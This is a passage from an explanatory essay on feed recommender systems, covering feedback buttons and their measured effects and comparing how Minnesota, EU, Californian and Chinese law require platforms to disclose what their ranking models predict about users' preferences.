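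Shirali then adds a button, such as one for showing disinterest, that takes a little effort to click and gives the user no direct benefit. Suppose the effort of a click counts as a loss of 0.5 and people spend twice as long on a gossip clip as on a lesson. She can now click the button and still open gossip almost half the time. Her initial loss falls from 8 to about 4.5, which is half the value of a gossip clip plus the 0.5 for the click. She gains 2 per lesson, so she recovers this loss sooner, and the critical horizon drops from 5 to 3.25.

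Clicking the button won't get her lessons if she keeps watching all the gossip she likes. The click gives the algorithm information about who she is, but the algorithm still chooses clips to maximise her viewing time. If she opens every gossip clip and stays twice as long as she would for a lesson, gossip produces more viewing time, however clearly she has asked for something else. Lessons become the better choice for the algorithm only when she opens gossip less than half the time. In this theory, the button helps only users who are already holding back.

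The theory relies on the strong assumptions that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has correct information about how each type of user behaves. Shirali acknowledges both simplifications, and the theory also leaves out the people who make the content. It assumes that our viewer's deliberate side fully controls whether she opens a clip, but a feed of short videos starts the next one automatically, so at midnight she may not have the control that the strategy requires.

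### Whether the buttons work

The best-known field test of such buttons, the Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), found that they did little. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Mozilla randomly assigned users to groups that determined which of YouTube's own feedback signals, if any, the button sent to the platform. It then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos.

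| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

If our viewer used YouTube, clicking "not interested" would have prevented about 11 of every 100 clips like the one she rejected that she would otherwise have received. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend its controls to block whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. That policy is reasonable, but few people would guess it from the button's label.

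A second test had nearly the opposite result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on the homepage worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on that topic on average.

The two tests measured different things, so several explanations are possible. One is that the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly without going back to the topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers may have rejected one gossip video and watched the next. Shirali's theory predicts that pressing the button works well when the person's viewing agrees with it and poorly when it doesn't. Neither test was designed to check this, but a researcher could do so by having half of the automated accounts keep watching the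 topic while they press the button.

A button also has no effect unless people use it. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. The small trial of Compass suggested that prompting people to say what they want may help. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use newer controls, such as Instagram's editable list of topics, or on how much their feeds change when they do.

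Critics can argue that controls mainly reassure people, since placebo controls made users happier with a feed and rewriting an editable film profile barely changed the recommendations. On this view, controls make matters worse, because users who believe they have dealt with the problem stop looking for other ways to do so.

The reply is that a small, clear signal can be enough, and Shirali's result and the automated accounts give this some support. But whether it is enough depends on what the platform does with the signal. In the example above, the button shortened the critical horizon from 5 items to 3.25, but the viewer still had to turn down more than half the gossip she was offered. Suppose instead that the platform obeyed the tap and stopped showing gossip, regardless of her watch time. She could watch the first clip, lose 0.5 by tapping the button, and gain 2 on every lesson afterwards.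 By the same arithmetic, her critical horizon would be 1.25 items, so even a very impatient user would find the tap worthwhile.

The critics are right about a button that only feeds a prediction of watch time, but wrong about one that the platform follows as an instruction. The two can look identical, so the platform should explain next to each button what it does. The button that feeds the prediction could say "Tap to help us predict what you will watch", and the one that the platform follows could say "Tap to stop seeing clips like this".

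## What the law requires systems to say

A label such as "Tap to help us predict what you will watch" would tell our viewer what her button does. A Minnesota statute comes closest to requiring such a label, because it distinguishes what people ask for from what they watch. European, Californian and Chinese rules instead give users things such as a copy of their profile or a way to switch it off.

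### Minnesota's definition of a preference

Minnesota passed its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act in 2024. In the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions*, an expressed preference is a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what a user wants from a platform. A platform can't base one on how long someone spends on content. It also can't use comments, reshares or similar actions, because people also comment on and reshare content they think is bad. Choices obtained through a manipulative interface don't count.

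Our viewer's midnight viewing therefore doesn't count as an expressed preference in the legal sense, while a request for language lessons that she typed in on Sunday would. Her "not interested" taps are harder to classify. They are specific and explicit, but a platform could dispute whether a tap at midnight is "considered". The definition doesn't mention likes, and a thumbs-up given seconds after reading might fail for the same reason.

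The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) sets out what a platform must post on its website, where a reasonable user would notice and understand it. The main duties are to publish:

- how the platform assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how it weights both against other signals in each ranking system
- every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much people viewed content that matched or went against their expressed preferences
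- how much people use the platform, including time spent, from light users to the heaviest 0.1%
- how many notifications it sends, with separate figures for each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

The duty to explain weights addresses a gap in Meta's system cards, which omit them. Under the Minnesota statute, a platform would have to explain how much a "not interested" tap counts. But the statute doesn't clearly require numbers, so a platform might write only "we give your feedback significant weight", and the state would have to decide whether that was enough.

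The duty to publish experiments could reveal even more. Suppose a platform tests autoplay on 5,000 people, with these invented results:

| Average per night | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 30 | 40 |
| Minutes on clips of a kind the user had asked to see less of | 6 | 18 |
| Minutes on everything else | 24 | 22 |

The test is a success by total viewing, but the second row shows that all of the increase came from clips users had asked to see less of. The platform would have to publish that result.

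The act applies to services of any size where people share user-generated content for social purposes. It excludes search engines, online shops and streaming services that supply their own content, and it probably doesn't cover an assistant with memory either. It requires only general disclosures, so our viewer would learn how the platform treats taps but not what it has inferred about her. The act also doesn't plainly require a platform to state what its models predict. A platform could report that explicit feedback makes up 10% of a clip's score and say little about what the other 90% measures.

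### The free-speech and trade-secret objections

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued Minnesota on June 30, 2025, the day before the state's transparency law took effect. According to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, the group's main argument is that ranking content is an editorial decision, so the First Amendment protects a platform from having to reveal its algorithm just as it protects a newspaper from having to reveal how editors choose stories. NetChoice claims this protection even for algorithms that urge people to stay on the product.

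NetChoice also argues that disclosure is an indirect way to control what platforms show. Paul Taske, its associate director of litigation, told the Minnesota Star Tribune (*‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025) that the law pressures websites to change how their algorithms distribute posts, which the government may not do directly or indirectly. For example, a platform that had to admit it gave users' requests almost no weight could face demands to give them more.

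Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, replied publicly that companies had tested "powerful and addictive new algorithms" on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". That is a reason to require the disclosure, especially of experiments, but it doesn't address the constitutional objection. Two lines of legal argument are better responses to that objection.

One objection is that not every feed is editorial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated some curated feeds as protected expression but did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* reports that a federal appeals court relied on this gap when it refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds. The report comes from EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the ruling. NetChoice had not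 shown how the restrictions burdened each company's expression. A feed that ranks purely by predicted watch time is the hardest kind to defend as an editor's judgement. But a court would need to know what a feed predicts to decide whether it is of that kind, and this is close to the information in dispute.

A compelled explanation is itself speech, but states can argue that they may compel some speech of this kind. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have let states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the burden isn't undue. In 2022, the federal appeals court for Florida applied this standard to that state's social media law. It found that most of the general disclosure requirements were probably lawful, but that the requirement to give a detailed reason for each removed post probably wasn't. In *X Corp.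 v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit took a stricter view of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

Minnesota's duties fall on both sides of this line. How much a "not interested" tap counts is a fact about a product, while how a platform judges the "quality of content" is closer to an opinion. NetChoice also argues that this phrase is too vague to follow. Jane Kirtley, a media law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that vagueness challenges have succeeded before. A court could strike down the duty about quality and keep the one about expressed preferences, which the law defines much more fully.

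On trade secrets, NetChoice says the law would make companies publish their algorithms, "their most valuable, closely guarded tools". This is an overstatement, because the text requires an explanation, not code. But weights and test results can be valuable too. Competitors could learn from years of published experiments, and spammers could use exact weights to push their posts up the feed. NetChoice (2025) adds that forced disclosure would take companies' property without compensation and that the duties reach data from outside Minnesota. The text supports the point about outside data, because it limits "users" to people in Minnesota but requires usage statistics to cover all "account holders", a term with no such limit.

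### Where the Minnesota law stands

As MediaPost reported in 2025, Ellison's office promised in an agreement with NetChoice not to enforce the law against the group's members until the court rules on its request for an injunction, with the last filing on that request due by January 23, 2026. The agreement doesn't protect platforms outside NetChoice.

Neither NetChoice's page on the case nor Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) mentions a ruling on the injunction. This only weakly suggests that the case is still undecided, because NetChoice's page also leaves out the agreement with the state. If the court has not ruled, the pause still applies, and the platforms that most Minnesotans use have had no practical reason to comply.

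This lawsuit is easy to confuse with a second one that has the same name and the same judge. NetChoice filed the second in April 2026 against a different Minnesota law, which requires social media platforms to show mental health warnings. Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, reported that the warning law was on hold as of July 1. The state was still seeking dismissal in August, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares the platforms' assurances about safety to those of tobacco companies. A ruling on one law need not decide the other, because the warning law would make platforms carry the state's message about social media, whereas section 325M.33 makes them describe their own systems.

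The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amends the transparency law but leaves its rules on preferences unchanged. It adds a duty, from July 2027, to explain how a platform estimates users' ages. The act also goes beyond disclosure by barring larger platforms from giving children aged 15 or younger feeds selected using their personal information, except for content from accounts they chose to follow.

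A more ambitious bill, HF 3980, would have come closer to making platforms name the version of a preference that they serve. track.mn's *HF3980* shows that it went to a House committee on March 5, 2026, and lists no later action. The Senate version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), would require platforms to:

1. list each recommender system, its inputs and where the data come from
2. sort the weights into four groups by importance
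3. publish each year the goals and performance measures they use to judge the teams that design recommenders
4. set feeds by default to maximise "long-term user value", meaning results that fit a user's "deliberate and forward-looking preferences or aspirations"

The fourth duty would make considered preference the legal default. Platforms would have to measure it from what users tell them, or from predictions of how users would answer surveys. The bill classes likes and dislikes as engagement, along with clicks and watching, so a thumbs-up could not count as a considered preference. Whenever platforms changed a recommender, they would also have to keep some users on the old design for at least 12 months, publish the results for users on both designs and pay for an independent audit.

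Sorting weights into four groups is a compromise with trade secrecy, and it can hide large differences between them. If watch time had a weight of 1,000 and "not interested" a weight of 10, both could be in the top group. Our viewer might learn more from the third duty, because a company that judges its designers by minutes watched would have to disclose that.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* explains that both bills follow the institute's model law, which a senator also introduced in Illinois.

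### European rules on feeds

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) covers online platforms run by all but the smallest companies. These platforms must state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. They must explain why the system suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Where users can choose between rankings, they must be able to switch directly from the part of the service that shows the ranked content.

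Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including her interests. This gives our viewer an alternative, though not necessarily a better feed. A feed that shows everybody the most-watched clips would comply, but it would reflect the pooled momentary preferences of other people instead of her own.

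Enforcement has focused more on user choice and platform design than on how precisely platforms describe their models. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram keep a user's choice of a feed that doesn't use profiling. Meta said it would appeal. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act, citing autoplay, endless scrolling and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

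### European rules on profiles and decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including companies that run chatbots or feeds. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people, without being asked, what it uses their data for. Article 14, which applies when the company didn't get the data from the person, also requires it to name the categories of data. Under Article 15, people can ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them. European regulators' guidelines on profiling say that this includes the data used to create a profile and the segments in which the company has placed the person. The volunteers in Dash and colleagues' study used these access rights to obtain their ChatGPT memories.

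Our viewer could therefore ask her platform for her profile and find "celebrity gossip" in it. A printout of an embedding would help her little, and Article 12 requires companies to answer in an intelligible form. But the right to a copy doesn't clearly require the platform to say that her score for gossip estimates watch time.

A stronger right applies to some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a system makes entirely on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Anyone subject to one can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

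The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

This kind of explanation would suit our viewer well. The platform could tell her, "If you had left each gossip clip after five seconds, a recipe would have come first tonight. If you had never tapped 'not interested', nothing would have changed." She could then work out that the feed depends on her watch time and not on her requests. But she would first have to show that the order of her clips affects her as significantly as being refused a contract would, and a single night's feed is unlikely to meet that test.

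The court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. Minnesota has no equivalent step because its disclosures are public from the start, which makes NetChoice's objection harder to accommodate there.

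In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR. One change would let companies refuse or charge for access requests when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies might use this change against people who request their data to donate it to research. Another change would reword Article 22 to clarify when companies may rely on automated decisions. Both changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

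### Inferences in California and tags in China

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to know what personal information larger businesses hold about them. In March 2022 the state's attorney general concluded, in opinion number 20-303, that this includes inferences a business has drawn itself, if it uses them to build a profile of someone. The statute lists preferences first among the things such a profile may reflect. A Californian viewer who asks should therefore receive an inference such as "likes celebrity gossip", even if the platform drew it from data she could already see.

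Under the opinion, a business must disclose what it has inferred about a person but not the algorithm it used. If it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it must justify doing so. This sensibly protects code, but our viewer gets the label without the fact she needs to interpret it. The opinion is also advisory, so courts give it weight but don't have to follow it.

From January 2027, California's newer rules on automated decisions will require covered businesses to tell people beforehand how the technology works and, on request, to explain the logic behind a result. The rules apply only to significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, so they do not cover ranking a video feed. Earlier drafts would also have covered profiling for behavioural advertising, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed that provision before adopting the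 rules in 2025.

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, go further on feeds. Article 16 requires services in mainland China to tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Article 17 requires services to offer either an easy way to turn recommendations off or an option that doesn't target personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the tags about them used for recommendations.

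The right to delete tags lets users change a profile as well as see it, but as with any editable profile, the changes matter only if the ranking depends on the tags. The duty to publish purposes could require a service to disclose what its model predicts. But a service could also try to satisfy it with "we help you discover content you enjoy", which leaves unclear whether "enjoy" means more than watching to the end.

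### Main parameters and versions of a preference

The European phrase "main parameters" sounds as if it should answer our viewer's question. Two hypothetical platforms could publish the same notice: "The main parameters are your viewing history, your feedback and a clip's popularity. Viewing history matters most because it is the best guide to your interests."

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
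| Most important input | Her viewing history | Her viewing history |
| What the model predicts | How long she will watch | Whether she will say tomorrow that the clip was worth her time |
| Top of her feed at midnight | Celebrity gossip | A language lesson |

Platform B also depends on viewing history because it has to predict most survey answers from behaviour. Both notices name the inputs correctly but omit what each platform uses them to predict. Khambatta and colleagues' two news recommenders also differed in what they predicted.

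There is a good argument that the notice breaks Article 27 anyway. The article requires platforms to disclose the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees, and on Platform A the decisive criterion is predicted watch time. A regulator could adopt that reading without new legislation. The platform would reply that a "parameter" is an input and that it has listed its inputs. The text is unclear on this point, and a requirement to state what each ranking model predicts would remove the doubt.

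None of these rules requires a platform to tell users how sure it is about their preferences. Minnesota's new act on children's accounts shows that legislators can write rules about certainty. After a new user has spent 25 hours on a larger platform, the platform must treat her as a child unless it is at least 80% confident that she is 16 or older, and the threshold rises to 90% after 50 hours. But the act covers only confidence about age, and it doesn't require the platform to tell her how confident it is.

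The numbers in the table below refer to the five levels of disclosure: that a model exists (1), what data it uses (2), what it has inferred (3), what it was trained to predict (4) and its level of confidence (5).

| Rule | Who is bound | Who is told | Levels reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, section 325M.33 | Social media platforms | The public | 1, part of 2, part of 4 |
| Minnesota, HF 3980 and SF 4380 (bills only) | Platforms that rank using personal data | The public | 1, 2, much of 4 |
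| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except the smallest companies' | Anyone who reads the terms | 1, 2, and 4 on a strict reading |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users | Users, through a setting | None directly; it requires a choice |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Almost anyone handling personal data | The person, unprompted | Part of 1, part of 2 |
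| GDPR, Article 15 | Almost anyone handling personal data | The person, on request | 2, 3 |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22, after C-203/22 | Those making significant automated decisions | The person affected, on request | 1, 2, 3, part of 4 |
| California, right to know | Larger businesses | The person, on request | 2, 3 |
| California, automated decisions (from 2027) | Businesses automating significant decisions | The person affected, before use and on request | 1, 2, part of 3, part of 4 |
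| China, Articles 16 and 17 | Recommendation services in mainland China | All users, with tags for each | 1, 3, possibly 4 |
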